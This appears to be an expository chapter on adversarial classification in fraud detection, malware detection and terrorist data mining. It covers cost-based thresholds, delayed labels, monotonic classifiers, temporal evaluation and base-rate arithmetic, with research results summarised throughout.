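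### A different threshold for every purchase

A spam filter can treat all missed spam as equally harmful, but in Elkan's example, a bank must flag larger payments at a lower estimated probability of fraud.

Suppose a classifier gives two purchases, one of £20 and one of £1,000, a 2% probability of fraud. The bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment, and £5 in fees and goodwill if it refuses an honest one. Approving the £20 purchase costs 0.02 × £20 = £0.40 on average, while refusing it costs 0.98 × £5 = £4.90, so the bank should approve it. Approving the £1,000 purchase costs £20 on average and refusing it still costs £4.90, so the bank should refuse it. In general, the bank should refuse a purchase of x pounds when the probability of fraud exceeds 5 / (5 + x), which is 20% for the £20 purchase and about 0.5% for the £1,000 one.

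An identity check, such as a one-time passcode sent to the customer's phone, gives the bank a cheaper option than refusing. Suppose that the check costs an honest customer 20p worth of time and that thieves fail it nine times in ten. These are the average costs of the three actions:

| Purchase | Approve | Refuse | Check identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | £0.40 | £4.90 | £0.24 |
| £1,000 | £20.00 | £4.90 | £2.20 |

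The check is the cheapest choice for both purchases. An honest customer who sets off a false alarm can type in a code and complete the purchase, so the error costs 20p instead of £5. The check also raises the probability of fraud above which the bank should refuse the £1,000 payment outright, from 0.5% to about 4.6%.

European law requires such checks for many electronic payments, and card payments that go through one have lower fraud rates. The EBA and ECB also found that the card fraud rate was about seventeen times higher for payments to payees outside the European Economic Area, where the check may not be required, than for domestic payments. Some of that gap may exist because foreign purchases are riskier anyway. Such comparisons can be misleading. Bank transfers with a check had a higher fraud rate than those without one, probably because banks apply the check more often to risky or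 large transfers.

The check also becomes less useful if thieves learn to pass it. UK Finance reports that criminals trick customers into revealing their passcodes, then use the codes to make purchases or add the card to a digital wallet. If thieves passed the check half the time, the average cost of checking the £1,000 purchase would rise from £2.20 to £10.20, and refusing the purchase would again be cheaper. The EBA (2025) reports that in new types of fraud, criminals often target payments exempt from the check or manipulate legitimate users into authenticating fraudulent payments.

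### Late and selective labels

Investigators can label a payment as fraudulent or genuine within a day, but they have time to check only a few. Cardholders discover most other frauds when they read their statements, and the paperwork for disputing a payment adds further delay. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, perhaps a month, the system records it as genuine. A fraud that both the bank and the cardholder overlook therefore enters the classifier's training data labeled as genuine. A refused payment may never get a label, because there is no charge to dispute.

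The larger of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' two datasets averages about 185,000 payments a day, so a one-week delay covers about 1.3 million payments. Under Christiano's formula for low-stakes tasks, the guarantee would not be useful until the system had handled about 1.7 trillion payments, which would take roughly 25,000 years. Under the milder penalty for delay that Joulani and colleagues discuss, the guarantee would become useful after about a week, ignoring constants. Because these estimates differ so much, the theory is little help in predicting whether a fraud classifier will keep up.

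Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied the question by simulating fraud investigations on 76.6 million online payments that European cardholders made between 2013 and 2015. About 0.2% of the payments were fraudulent. The simulated investigators checked 100 cards a day and labelled all the recent payments on them. The labels for all other payments arrived a week later.

The investigators' labels are recent, but they come only from cards that the classifier already found suspicious. A classifier trained on them alone sees few ordinary payments. The delayed labels cover all payments but may be out of date, because customers change their spending habits and thieves change their methods. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each kind of label and averaged the two scores. Each classifier combined decision trees, which sort payments by a series of yes-or-no questions. These are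 the results for the larger dataset:

| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards among those checked |
|---|---|
| Both kinds, in separate classifiers | 37% |
| Investigators' labels only | 32% |
| All labels from the latest week, with no delay | 30% |
| Both kinds, mixed together | 25% |
| Delayed labels only | 25% |

The combined method even beat a classifier that received every label from the latest week immediately, which no bank could arrange. That classifier ranked payments better overall, but investigators see only the top of the list. There, the classifier mainly needs to distinguish frauds from honest payments that look like fraud, and the investigators' labels include many such cases.

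Importance weighting, a standard correction for unrepresentative labels, made the results worse. It gives less weight to the kinds of examples over-represented in the training data. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied it to the investigators' labels, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell from 32% to 26%. The correction reduced the influence of the most suspicious payments, which the classifier most needed to learn from.

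With a 15-day delay, retraining on the delayed labels alone barely helped, and most of the improvement came from investigators' quick labels. A classifier that was never updated achieved 23%, one retrained every day on delayed labels achieved 24%, and the combined method achieved 38%. In the smaller dataset, the figures were 20%, 24% and 38%.

Even with the best method, about 63 of every 100 cards that investigators checked had no fraud on them. Each false alarm takes only a phone call and some of an investigator's time, but with too many, investigators may start to ignore the alerts. More staff would help somewhat. In the smaller dataset, increasing the number of checks from 100 to 300 cards a day raised the method's catch from 40% to 48% of the maximum possible for each number of checks.

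Card fraud is also common enough to provide many examples, which is one reason the security writer Bruce Schneier has contrasted it with terrorism.

### How much should a thief take?

A thief who takes more money from a card is more likely to attract attention. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio) models this kind of trade-off as a game. The attacker gains a reward from each attack and receives a fixed penalty if the defender detects it. For a card thief, that penalty could be the money he would have taken later if the card had stayed open. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains and also receives a penalty for false alarms. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

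Suppose a thief can take any multiple of £100 up to £1,000, and being caught would lose him £1,000 from later thefts. If the bank flags every payment of £600 or more, he will take £500 and never be caught. This rule limits his gain, but it also flags every honest payment of £600 or more.

The bank can do better by choosing its limit at random for each payment. Suppose it has a 10% chance of setting each of the limits £600, £700, £800, £900 and £1,000, and a 50% chance of setting no limit. It then flags a £600 payment 10% of the time and a £1,000 payment 50% of the time. The thief's average gain from taking £600 is £600 − 0.1 × £1,000 = £500, and from taking £1,000 it is £1,000 − 0.5 × £1,000 = £500. The amounts in between give the same result, so he still cannot average more than £500. If honest payments are spread evenly over those five amounts, the bank now flags 30% of them instead of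 all of them.

In general, the bank should choose each limit with a probability equal to the extra reward at that step divided by the cost of detection, here £100 / £1,000. The thief must also be unpredictable. In equilibrium he concentrates on the larger amounts and chooses each one, over most of that range, in proportion to how often honest customers spend it. If he favoured one amount more than that, the bank could profit by flagging it more often. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that the defender's equilibrium strategy also limits the damage from an attacker who behaves differently, if the defender has the costs and rewards right.

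When false alarms cost more, the defender should raise its limits, which lets the attacker steal more. Banks therefore have another reason to use identity checks, which reduce the cost of false alarms. Secrecy also helps the defender. In a simulated attack on a computer network, adding a second kind of evidence helped the defender, but much of the benefit was lost once the attacker knew about it. Banks seem to agree that secrecy helps, since Dal Pozzolo and colleagues could not publish any of their partner's real rules, which were confidential.

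The model assumes that the attacker keeps his reward even if he is detected. This fits fraud that a bank discovers after approving a payment, but not fraud that it stops by refusing the payment. Dritsoula and colleagues exclude spam filtering for the same reason, since a spammer gains nothing from a blocked message. They tested the model only on simulated examples. The average UK loss fell to £158, as it would if thieves were taking less to avoid notice, but UK Finance attributes the fall to passcodes and other identity checks.

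### When the rightful owner pays

These defences work much less well when a criminal persuades the account's owner to make the payment, because the device, location and password are all genuine and the owner passes any identity check. In the earlier example, a 20p check on a £1,000 payment would not stop the fraud.

British banks call this authorised push payment fraud when the victim sends a bank transfer. UK Finance recorded £576.4 million in losses from it in 2025, up 19% in a year and almost as much as the losses from all card fraud. About 248,000 cases were recorded, and the average loss was roughly £2,300, about fifteen times the average for card fraud.

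Fake investments accounted for £221.5 million of the losses, or about £14,900 per case. Victims who trust the seller tend to ignore the bank's warnings. The scams often start with small payments that do not look unusual, which makes the larger ones that follow harder to detect. Victims may take years to realise what has happened, so the labels can arrive too late to be useful.

Customers also bear more of the losses when a bank misses a scam or fraudulent transfer than when it misses card fraud. UK banks refund almost all victims of unauthorised card fraud, but investment scam victims got back 48% of their losses in 2025. Across the European Economic Area, customers bore 38% of the losses from card fraud in 2024 and about 85% of those from fraudulent transfers. A single missed scam can be disastrous for a customer who loses their savings, even if it is a small part of the bank's fraud total.

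Banks do better against scams in which the victim means to pay a real business or person and the criminal redirects the money. Such scams made up over half of authorised fraud losses in 2020 and less than a quarter in 2025. In these cases the bank can check whether the name the customer typed matches the name on the receiving account. That check does not help when a fake investment firm gives the name on its own account.

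Criminals have begun to use the same kind of persuasion with cards. *Watch out for the 'hybrid' payment scam that banks refuse to refund*, from the British consumer group Which?, describes scammers who convince victims to approve card payments as well as transfers. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service told Which? in June 2026 that complaints about scams that mix payment types were still rising. UK Finance's card figures cover only unauthorised payments and its scam figures cover bank transfers, so neither appears to include card payments that victims were tricked into approving. If thieves move to this method, the official rate of card fraud could keep falling while customers lose more.

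## Malicious software

A scammer can make a fraudulent payment look genuine by getting the account's owner to send it. A malware writer has less freedom, because the disguised program still has to run on the victim's computer and do its harm. Some malware detectors now rely on this constraint.

Malicious software, or malware, includes programs that steal passwords, spy on users, or encrypt a company's files and demand a ransom. Antivirus products traditionally look for signatures, patterns that identify a known malicious file. Signatures miss most new malware, so many products also use classifiers trained on malicious and harmless programs. These classifiers often rely on static analysis, which examines a file without running it and records features such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls.

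### Changing the features and changing the program

A malware classifier receives each program as a list of numbers, often with a 1 for each feature the program has and a 0 for each it lacks. Researchers can test the classifier by changing this list directly, which they call an attack in feature space. A real attacker has to work in the problem space, which means changing the program itself, and there may be no working program that matches the list the attacker wants.

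Much of the research on evasion models attacks only in feature space. For example, *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) represents the attacker as a rule that takes one list of features and returns another. That is reasonable for spam, because a spammer can type almost any set of words. It is harder to change a program without breaking it. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker can change the colour of every pixel in an image and still have a valid image. But replacing a program's command to write a file with a command to read one changes what the program does, and changing an arbitrary byte can make it crash.

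*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four constraints on a real attack. The available transformations are the changes an attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but not removing it. Preserved semantics means the altered program must still do what the original did, which the attacker can check with tests. Plausibility means the program should look ordinary to a person who inspects it. Robustness to preprocessing means the attacker's changes must survive any cleaning before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs.

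These constraints make it hard to change one feature alone. An attacker who adds a call to a system function may also have to supply valid inputs and import other code, which adds more features. These extra features, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features, can raise or lower the classifier's score, and the attacker usually can't calculate their effect in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the same limits. A defender who shows that no permitted change to the features evades the classifier has therefore ruled out real attacks too, as long as the limits are described correctly. A successful feature-space attack does not imply a real one, however, because it may not correspond to any working program.

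The constraints did not protect the classifiers that Pierazzi and colleagues tested. They used about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018 and attacked two classifiers, the well-known DREBIN and a version of it hardened against evasion. The simulated attacker knew everything about the classifier and only added material to the malicious apps. Every app they generated evaded its target, not counting apps on which their software crashed.

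The hardened classifier spreads its weights over more features, so an attacker has to change more of them. The attack changed more features than it did against the ordinary version, but the resulting apps were hardly more unusual in size or complexity, so counting changed features overstated the strength of the defence.

Attackers can easily add material to a malicious program because nobody reads it, and a computer runs the padded version about as well as the original. By contrast, a misspelled advertisement becomes harder to understand, and a disguised request to a language model may get a worse answer. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) concludes that defences which assume small changes, as many for images do, are unrealistic for malware. Removing material is much harder, because the program must keep the behaviour that makes it work.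 Ransomware, for example, has to read and write files.

### A score that padding cannot lower

Lowd and Meek's spammers added innocent words to outweigh the incriminating ones, and malware authors can do the same with innocent code or text. A monotonic classifier prevents this by never letting an added feature lower the score. If x and x′ are the feature lists of two programs, and f is the classifier's score, the rule is

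if x ≤ x′ in every feature, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Suppose an ordinary classifier adds 2 points if a program uses a packer, a tool that hides a program's contents, and 3 points if it deletes many files. It subtracts 1 point each for help text, a printing function and a language menu, which are more common in harmless programs. The monotonic version adds the same points but ignores those last three features. Both classifiers flag any program that scores above 4.

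| Program | Ordinary score | Monotonic score |
|---|---|---|
| Malware that uses a packer and deletes many files | 5 | 5 |
| The same malware with the three innocent features added | 2 | 5 |
| A harmless installer with all five features | 2 | 5 |

The ordinary classifier flags the original malware and clears the harmless installer, but padding gets the malware past it. The monotonic classifier flags both versions of the malware, but it also flags the installer. Raising its threshold to 5 would clear the installer and let both versions of the malware through. No classifier using only these five features could flag the padded malware and clear the installer, because the two have the same features.

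A classifier can avoid this problem by using evidence of innocence that an attacker cannot add. Software companies sign their programs with a secret digital key, and malware authors would find it hard to get a trusted company's signature. The classifier can therefore add 2 points if a program lacks a trusted signature. Both versions of the malware now score 7 and a signed installer scores 5, so a threshold of 6 separates them. An attacker can easily remove a program's signature, but that only raises its score.

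Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a monotonic classifier for Windows programs. They checked which of 13 feature categories from an earlier detector an attacker could easily change in both directions. They dropped the internet addresses that a program contacts, for example, because an attacker can move to another server. They kept eight categories, including imported functions and file operations, which left about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features.

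Incer and colleagues first had to rewrite some features. If each brand of packer had its own feature, an attacker could change a 1 to a 0 by switching brands, so they used a single feature for any packer. They replaced counts with thresholds, such as "opened at least 32 files", which extra activity can meet but not undo. They trusted signatures only from well-known companies that had signed at least 100 harmless programs in the study's data and no malicious ones.

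*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same idea to detectors that watch a program while it runs. A new line in the execution log can raise the estimated probability of malware but never lower it, so malware cannot bring the estimate back down by following a suspicious action with a long stretch of ordinary behaviour.

### What the guarantee costs

Incer and colleagues trained their classifiers on 500,000 scans made before a chosen date, tested them on the next 40,000, and repeated this for five dates in 2013 and 2014. With nobody trying to evade detection, and at a false positive rate of about 1%, an ordinary classifier with all the features caught 74.6% of the malware on average, and the monotonic one caught 61.9%. Incer and colleagues expected the ordinary classifier to offer essentially no security under attack. No combination of the easy changes they had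 considered could get a detected program past the monotonic classifier.

They recovered most of the loss by running both classifiers and flagging a program if either one did. False alarms from the two add up, so each needs a stricter threshold than it would alone. In one combination, a monotonic classifier that caught 56% of malware and an ordinary one that caught 69% together caught 73%, with a false positive rate of 1.1%. Used alone with a looser threshold, the ordinary classifier had caught 74% on the same test, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. An attacker who knew both classifiers could try to hide the extra 17% by padding, but the monotonic classifier would still catch its 56%.

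Microsoft built on this research in late 2018 by adding monotonic classifiers to its Defender antivirus software. They run alongside ordinary classifiers, and another model combines their outputs. As in the experiment, the monotonic models detect less malware overall but catch some that the others miss because of innocent features. Microsoft reports that one of them uniquely blocks malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. This is good evidence that the models are useful in practice, although the figure is Microsoft's own, and the company doesn't give a false alarm rate or the total number of devices.

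The classifiers run on Microsoft's servers, which also makes it harder for attackers to learn about them. Malware authors used to test each new version against a copy of the antivirus program on their own machines and release it only when the program didn't detect it. Testing against an online classifier means sending the malware to Microsoft, which can watch the attempts and respond before the attack begins.

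Recent work suggests that the loss of accuracy may be avoidable. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) traces the padding problem in Android detectors to the way linear classifiers and simple neural networks add up the evidence from each feature. The paper's detector, MalSets, turns each feature into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position across all features. If one suspicious feature has a value of 0.9 in some position, adding two innocent ones with 0.1 and 0.2 would cut the average to 0.4 but leave the maximum at 0.9. A monotonic final step turns these maximums into a score.

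Herzog and colleagues report that none of five families of attack evaded MalSets and that it matched the best detectors when there was no attack. MalSets is monotonic, so adding harmless features to a program cannot make the detector rate it as less malicious. The researchers attribute its accuracy to the step that encodes each feature, which can learn any pattern because only the later steps need to be monotonic. All of the attacks added material, so the results do not cover attackers who remove or rewrite code.

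### Attacks that do more than add

The guarantee covers only the changes its designers thought of. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of an attacker who replaces one Windows function for creating files with another that does the same job. This lowers the count of the original function, so the attacker can evade a monotonic classifier that relies on it. Counting both functions as a single feature fixes this, much as Li and Vorobeychik grouped synonyms in spam. Proportions are also unsafe as features, because an attacker who cannot remove suspicious text from a program can still reduce its share by adding other text.

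Gimenez and colleagues also proved that any detector that resists a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier with suitable features. The theorem doesn't help much in finding those features, because the detector's own score could serve as the only feature. Their practical system, ERDALT, learns the features from examples of attacks, so its robustness is guaranteed only if those examples include every kind of change an attacker can make.

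Microsoft describes criminals who impersonated real businesses to obtain certificates that computers trust, and the LockerGoga ransomware used against industrial companies in 2019 was signed with such a certificate. These cases undermine Incer and colleagues' assumption that getting malware signed by a trusted company is infeasible. Microsoft's monotonic models caught such attacks because they ignore certificates. Incer and colleagues' shorter list of well-known signers would be harder for attackers to join, but an attacker who stole a listed company's signing key would benefit from its reputation.

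Another defence is adversarial training, in which the defender generates disguised malware, adds it to the training data with the correct label, and retrains. Li and Vorobeychik repeated this until the attacker found nothing new, and proved that, if the process converges, it minimises an upper bound on the classifier's loss under the attack they modelled. The method works with almost any classifier and needs no list of one-way features. However, *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that earlier studies found that retraining on disguised malware drastically increased false positives. The paper instead trains classifiers to be robust only against small changes to a PDF file's structure, which keeps false positives low but does not cover the large additions that attackers can easily make.

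### Testing on the future

Published malware classifiers often look nearly perfect. Some studies report an F1 score of up to 0.99, where F1 combines precision (P) with the share of malware caught (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that most of the high F1 scores reported for Android malware classifiers, including some of their own, came from test conditions that could not occur in deployment.

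The usual test, cross-validation, shuffles all the samples and divides them into, say, ten parts. The classifier is trained on nine parts and tested on the tenth, and this is repeated until each part has been used for testing. Shuffling mixes old samples with new ones, and malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a family that first appeared in 2016 will probably have members in both the training and the test data. The classifier then only has to recognise relatives of programs it was trained on. In real use, the first members of a new family arrive before the classifier has been trained on any examples of it.

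A classifier can also appear to detect malware when it is only separating old apps from new ones. This can happen if the malicious apps in a collection are older than the harmless ones, because the classifier can learn to recognise functions that Android added in between.

Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, in line with estimates for Android apps in general. They trained DREBIN and another classifier, MaMaDroid, on the apps from 2014 and tested them on those from the next two years. These are the F1 scores:

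| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Dates mixed, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Same dates, 90% malware in training and testing | 0.94 | 0.96 |

An F1 of 0.58 could mean that 90% of flagged apps are malicious but the classifier catches only 43% of the malware. The last row shows that a classifier tested in the right order can still get an excellent score if the test has an unrealistically high share of malware, mainly because there are few harmless apps to flag by mistake. The choice of test also changed which classifier seemed best. MaMaDroid looked best in the original papers but came last in the realistic test, behind DREBIN and a neural network that did best over the two years.

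False alarms can also increase as a classifier ages. The ordinary classifier that Incer and colleagues trained on scans up to March 2013 caught 68% of malware at first, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. By June 2014 it caught 47%, and its false positive rate was 3.8%, after reaching 9.6% in between. The monotonic classifier's detection rate fell from 57% to 44% over the same period, and its false positive rate rose about as much as the ordinary classifier's. Monotonicity protects against padding, but evidently not against new kinds of malware or harmless software.

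It is unclear how much of this decline comes from attackers deliberately evading detection. Ordinary software changes as well, and malware authors have other reasons to rewrite their programs. Pierazzi and colleagues shuffled the dates in their experiment so they could tell whether a disguised app passed because of its disguise or because the classifier was out of date.

Herzog and colleagues used a newer collection of 224,965 Google Play apps, dated over four years. In the test period, 85% of the distinct features, such as permissions, web addresses and component names, had never appeared in the training year. Standard detectors use a fixed list of features, commonly 10,000, and ignore everything else. In this collection, such a list covered 28% of a typical app's features in the training year and 27% in the test period, so these detectors ignore most of an app from the start. MalSets instead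 uses a general text encoder, which can process features that did not exist when the detector was trained.

Retraining helps, but *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of Pendlebury and colleagues' study, found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. One difficulty is that reliable labels arrive late. Researchers usually take their labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many antivirus products, and the verdicts on a new file can take about a year to settle. Human analysts can provide labels sooner, as fraud investigators do for banks. Incer and colleagues cite an earlier system that caught 72% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.5%, and 89% when analysts examined a small number of files it selected.

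Pendlebury and colleagues also excluded some of the hardest cases. They counted an app as malicious if at least four products flagged it and as harmless if none did, and left out the apps in between, about 13% of the collection they drew on. A deployed classifier must classify those too, so even the realistic scores may be somewhat too high.

### Why anomaly detection was rarely deployed

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson raised several of these problems in *Outside the Closed World*, a 2010 paper about detecting intruders on computer networks. Researchers had spent years on anomaly detection, in which a program learns what normal traffic looks like and flags anything different. In principle this could catch previously unseen attacks, but the networks in use relied almost entirely on signatures of known attacks.

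Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is poorly suited to detecting network attacks as anomalies. Learning methods are good at finding things that resemble their training examples, but an anomaly detector has to recognise attacks after training only on normal traffic. Normal traffic also varies so much that unusual events are common, and most are harmless. An operator who gets an alert about an unusual event still has to work out whether it is an attack and what to do about it.

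They also stressed that a shop loses almost nothing by recommending the wrong book, whereas every false alarm on a network takes up an analyst's time and one missed intrusion can do serious damage. Finally, they found the evaluations weak, partly because privacy concerns kept realistic traffic data from being published.

Malware classifiers avoid the first of these difficulties because they learn from examples of both malicious and harmless programs. Files are also easier to share than private network traffic, and the field now has large, timestamped collections and rules for testing on them. Monotonic models add a guarantee against one easy kind of attack, and their use in Defender shows that learned detectors can be worth deploying. But these solutions apply mostly to files. They do little to help an operator interpret strange network traffic, and they do not make errors less serious.

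### One false alarm on many computers

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers an update that wrongly identified a Windows system file, svchost.exe, as a virus. Windows needs this file to run many of its background services. On computers with a common version of Windows XP, the antivirus program removed or isolated the file, and the machines lost their network connections or kept restarting. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, because computers without a connection could not download the correction. Some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed non-urgent operations.

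A faulty signature caused the incident, not a learned model, so it isn't evidence of how often classifiers make mistakes. But the damage would have been the same if a classifier had flagged the file. A false positive rate usually counts each distinct file once, whether it is an obscure game on 50 computers or a system file on 50 million. A classifier with a very low rate can therefore still cause a disaster if it flags an important system file, and automatic updates can spread that error worldwide within hours.

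A monotonic classifier is less able to avoid flagging harmless system files on its own. Microsoft's signature is the best evidence that svchost.exe is harmless, but a model that ignores certificates cannot use it. These files need separate protection, such as a list of programs that the antivirus software may never remove.

The threshold should also depend on how many computers have the file, as a bank's threshold depends on the size of a payment. Suppose that wrongly removing a file from one office computer costs £20 in staff time, while missing malware there costs £20,000. The company should remove the file if the probability that it is malicious exceeds 20 / 20,020, or about 0.1%. If the file is on every computer and either mistake would stop all work, at a cost of £2 million, the threshold rises to 50%. Testing the removal on a few computers first would make a false alarm much cheaper,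 but would leave real malware on the others for longer.

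## Searching whole populations for rare offenders

About one in ten of the Android apps that Pendlebury and colleagues tested was malicious. Terrorists are far rarer than that, so when a government searches everyone's phone calls and purchases for them, almost everyone it flags may be innocent, even if the classifier is very accurate.

The US government began several such searches after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The best known, Total Information Awareness, aimed to collect as much data as possible about everyone and look for patterns that might indicate a plot. Congress ended its funding in September 2003, but a government audit in May 2004 listed 122 federal data-mining programs that used personal information.

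Schneier (2006), in *Data Mining for Terrorists*, argued that searching whole populations for terrorists could not work. In his view, data mining (searching large collections of data for patterns) works best when there is a well-defined profile to look for, a reasonable number of attacks each year, and little harm from false alarms. Card fraud meets all three conditions. Many thieves buy the same kinds of goods, about 1% of American cards were stolen and misused each year, and a false alarm leads only to a phone call.

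Terrorist plots meet none of these conditions. They are rare, and each is different. A false alarm takes investigators away from better leads and can restrict an innocent person's liberty. Schneier (2007) added in *How to Not Catch Terrorists* that the warning signs also appear in harmless schemes such as surprise birthday parties and corporate takeovers. Abbott (2010), a data miner, noted in *Data Mining and Privacy...again* that such rare events also leave too few training examples to show that a pattern is more than chance.

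### From base rate to precision

Schneier's argument about rarity is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose a classifier scores N inputs. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate (the share of harmful inputs it flags) and f for the false-positive rate (the share of harmless inputs it flags). It then flags N × b × d harmful inputs and N × (1 − b) × f harmless ones. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives the precision, and N cancels out:

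precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

At Schneier's base rate of 1%, thieves misuse 100 out of 10,000 cards. A classifier with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 99 of those cards and 99 of the other 9,900, so half of its flags are right.

The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of expecting 99% of the flags to be right because the classifier is right about 99% of the cards. If a classifier catches nearly every harmful input and its false-positive rate equals the base rate, about half its flags are right. If the base rate is lower than the false-positive rate, most of its flags are wrong.

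For terrorism, Schneier assumed a trillion events a year, ten of them real plots. That is about ten emails, calls, purchases and the like per American per day. He also assumed a system with a 1% false-positive rate that missed only one plot in a thousand. It would raise ten billion false alarms a year, which is about 27 million a day, or a billion for each real plot. Cutting the false-positive rate to one in a million would still leave about 2,750 false alarms a day, and the stricter threshold would miss some of the plots. By the rule of thumb, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100 billion for half the flags to be right.

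The same arithmetic limits the network intrusion detectors that Sommer and Paxson wrote about. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a system that records a million events a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. Like Schneier, the US National Research Council (2008), in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists*, judged that identifying terrorists automatically by data mining was not feasible.

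### What counts as one case

Some commenters on Schneier's essay objected that he had counted cards in one case and events in the other. A card makes many payments and a plotter leaves many traces, so the two base rates are not comparable. The commenters were right that the choice of unit matters. In his 2007 article, Schneier counted a billion possible plots a year, one of them real. Floyd Rudmin, whose analysis appears in Schneier's *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, counted people instead, supposing that 1,000 of 300 million Americans were terrorists.

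The table applies Schneier's error rates (99.9% detection, 1% false positives) to each way of counting. The card payment row uses the European data that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied.

| What the classifier scores | Number scored | Real cases | False alarms per real case caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 1 trillion | 10 | 1 billion |
| Possible plots | 1 billion | 1 | 10 million |
| People | 300 million | 1,000 | 3,000 |
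| Online card payments | 76.6 million | about 150,000 | 5 |
| Cards | 900 million | 9 million | 1 |

The gap shrinks from a factor of a billion to about 600 if we count people and payments, which is a fairer comparison than counting events and cards. Even then, one setting requires investigating 3,000 people where the other requires calling five customers.

The row for people also assumes a better classifier than it appears to. A system with a 1% error rate per event would raise ten billion false alarms a year, or about 33 for every American, so it would flag practically everyone. To flag only 1% of innocent people, a classifier has to combine thousands of events in each person's life into one accurate score.

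Rudmin assumed a much lower false-positive rate, 0.01%, and a detection rate of 40%. His system would flag 400 terrorists and about 30,000 innocent people, for a precision of 1.3%. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.001%, precision would rise to 23%. He called even this system useless because it was worse than flipping a coin.

Several readers spotted the mistake in that comparison. A list chosen by coin flip would contain one terrorist per 300,000 people, the same rate as in the whole population, while Rudmin's first list would contain one per 76. The value of such a list depends on what the agency does with it, and one reader pointed out that Rudmin had left out the costs.

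At a precision of 1.3%, the list has 75 innocent people for each terrorist. By the cost rule for thresholds, following up every name is therefore worthwhile if missing a terrorist does more than 75 times as much harm as wrongly pursuing one innocent person. The harm of a false alarm depends on the follow-up. If an analyst spent an hour reading records for each of the 30,000 false alarms, the work would keep fewer than 20 analysts busy for a year, whereas arresting everyone on the list would mean arresting 75 innocent people for each terrorist.

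Data miners have defended their work on similar grounds. SmartData Collective's *Data Mining and Terrorism… Counterpoint* accepts Schneier's arithmetic but points out that many classifiers produce probabilities, which their users rely on to decide whom to look at first. A ranking can be useful even if it isn't accurate enough to justify accusing anyone. Abbott quotes a data miner at the US National Security Agency (NSA) who expected to be wrong 99% of the time and thought that was far better than guessing.

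Banks rank cards for their fraud investigators in much the same way, but they have thousands of labelled frauds to check the ranking against. An agency looking for ten plots a year could use a worthless ranking for a long time without finding out. Schneier cites only one result. The *New York Times* reported that the NSA's eavesdropping program produced thousands of tips a month, and he writes that all of them were false alarms.

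### Starting from suspects

A search can begin with a smaller group in which offenders are more common. Suppose the police know of 10,000 people who have been in contact with a terrorist group, and ten of them are plotting an attack, a base rate of 0.1%. A classifier with Schneier's error rates would almost certainly flag all ten plotters, along with about 100 innocent people. The number of false alarms per terrorist falls from 3,000 to ten, even though the error rates are the same.

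Schneier did not object to this. He wanted investigators to decide whom to look into and to use computers to help them, and he objected to searches that begin with everyone. But a search that starts from suspects cannot find an offender who has no link to them. Schneier's own example is the Unabomber, who worked alone and sent bombs through the American mail for years. One of his readers made a similar point about profiles, noting that a search limited to people with ties to certain countries would not have found Timothy McVeigh, the American who bombed a government building in Oklahoma City in 1995.

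### Adding a second test

As another reader noted, doctors look for rare diseases by screening many people with a test that misses few cases, then giving a stricter test to those who screen positive. Suppose an agency did the same with Rudmin's 300 million people and 1,000 terrorists. Its screening test catches 90% of terrorists and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. The second test also catches 90%, but wrongly flags only 0.1%.

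If the two tests err independently, the chance that both wrongly flag an innocent person is the product of the two rates:

1% × 0.1% = 0.001%.

That leaves about 3,000 innocent people out of 300 million. At the opposite extreme, the first test has already flagged everyone the second test would wrongly flag. If the second test were given to everyone, it would wrongly flag 300,000 people, and all of them would still be on the list.

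| | Terrorists flagged | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 900 | 3,000,000 | 0.03% |
| Both tests, independent errors | 810 | 3,000 | 21% |
| Both tests, fully overlapping errors | 810 | 300,000 | 0.27% |

Two tests are likely to flag the same innocent people if both use the same records. Any program that reads those records, however strict it is, may flag a farmer who buys fertiliser, phones relatives in a war zone and sends them money. A second test helps much more if it uses a different kind of evidence, such as an interview.

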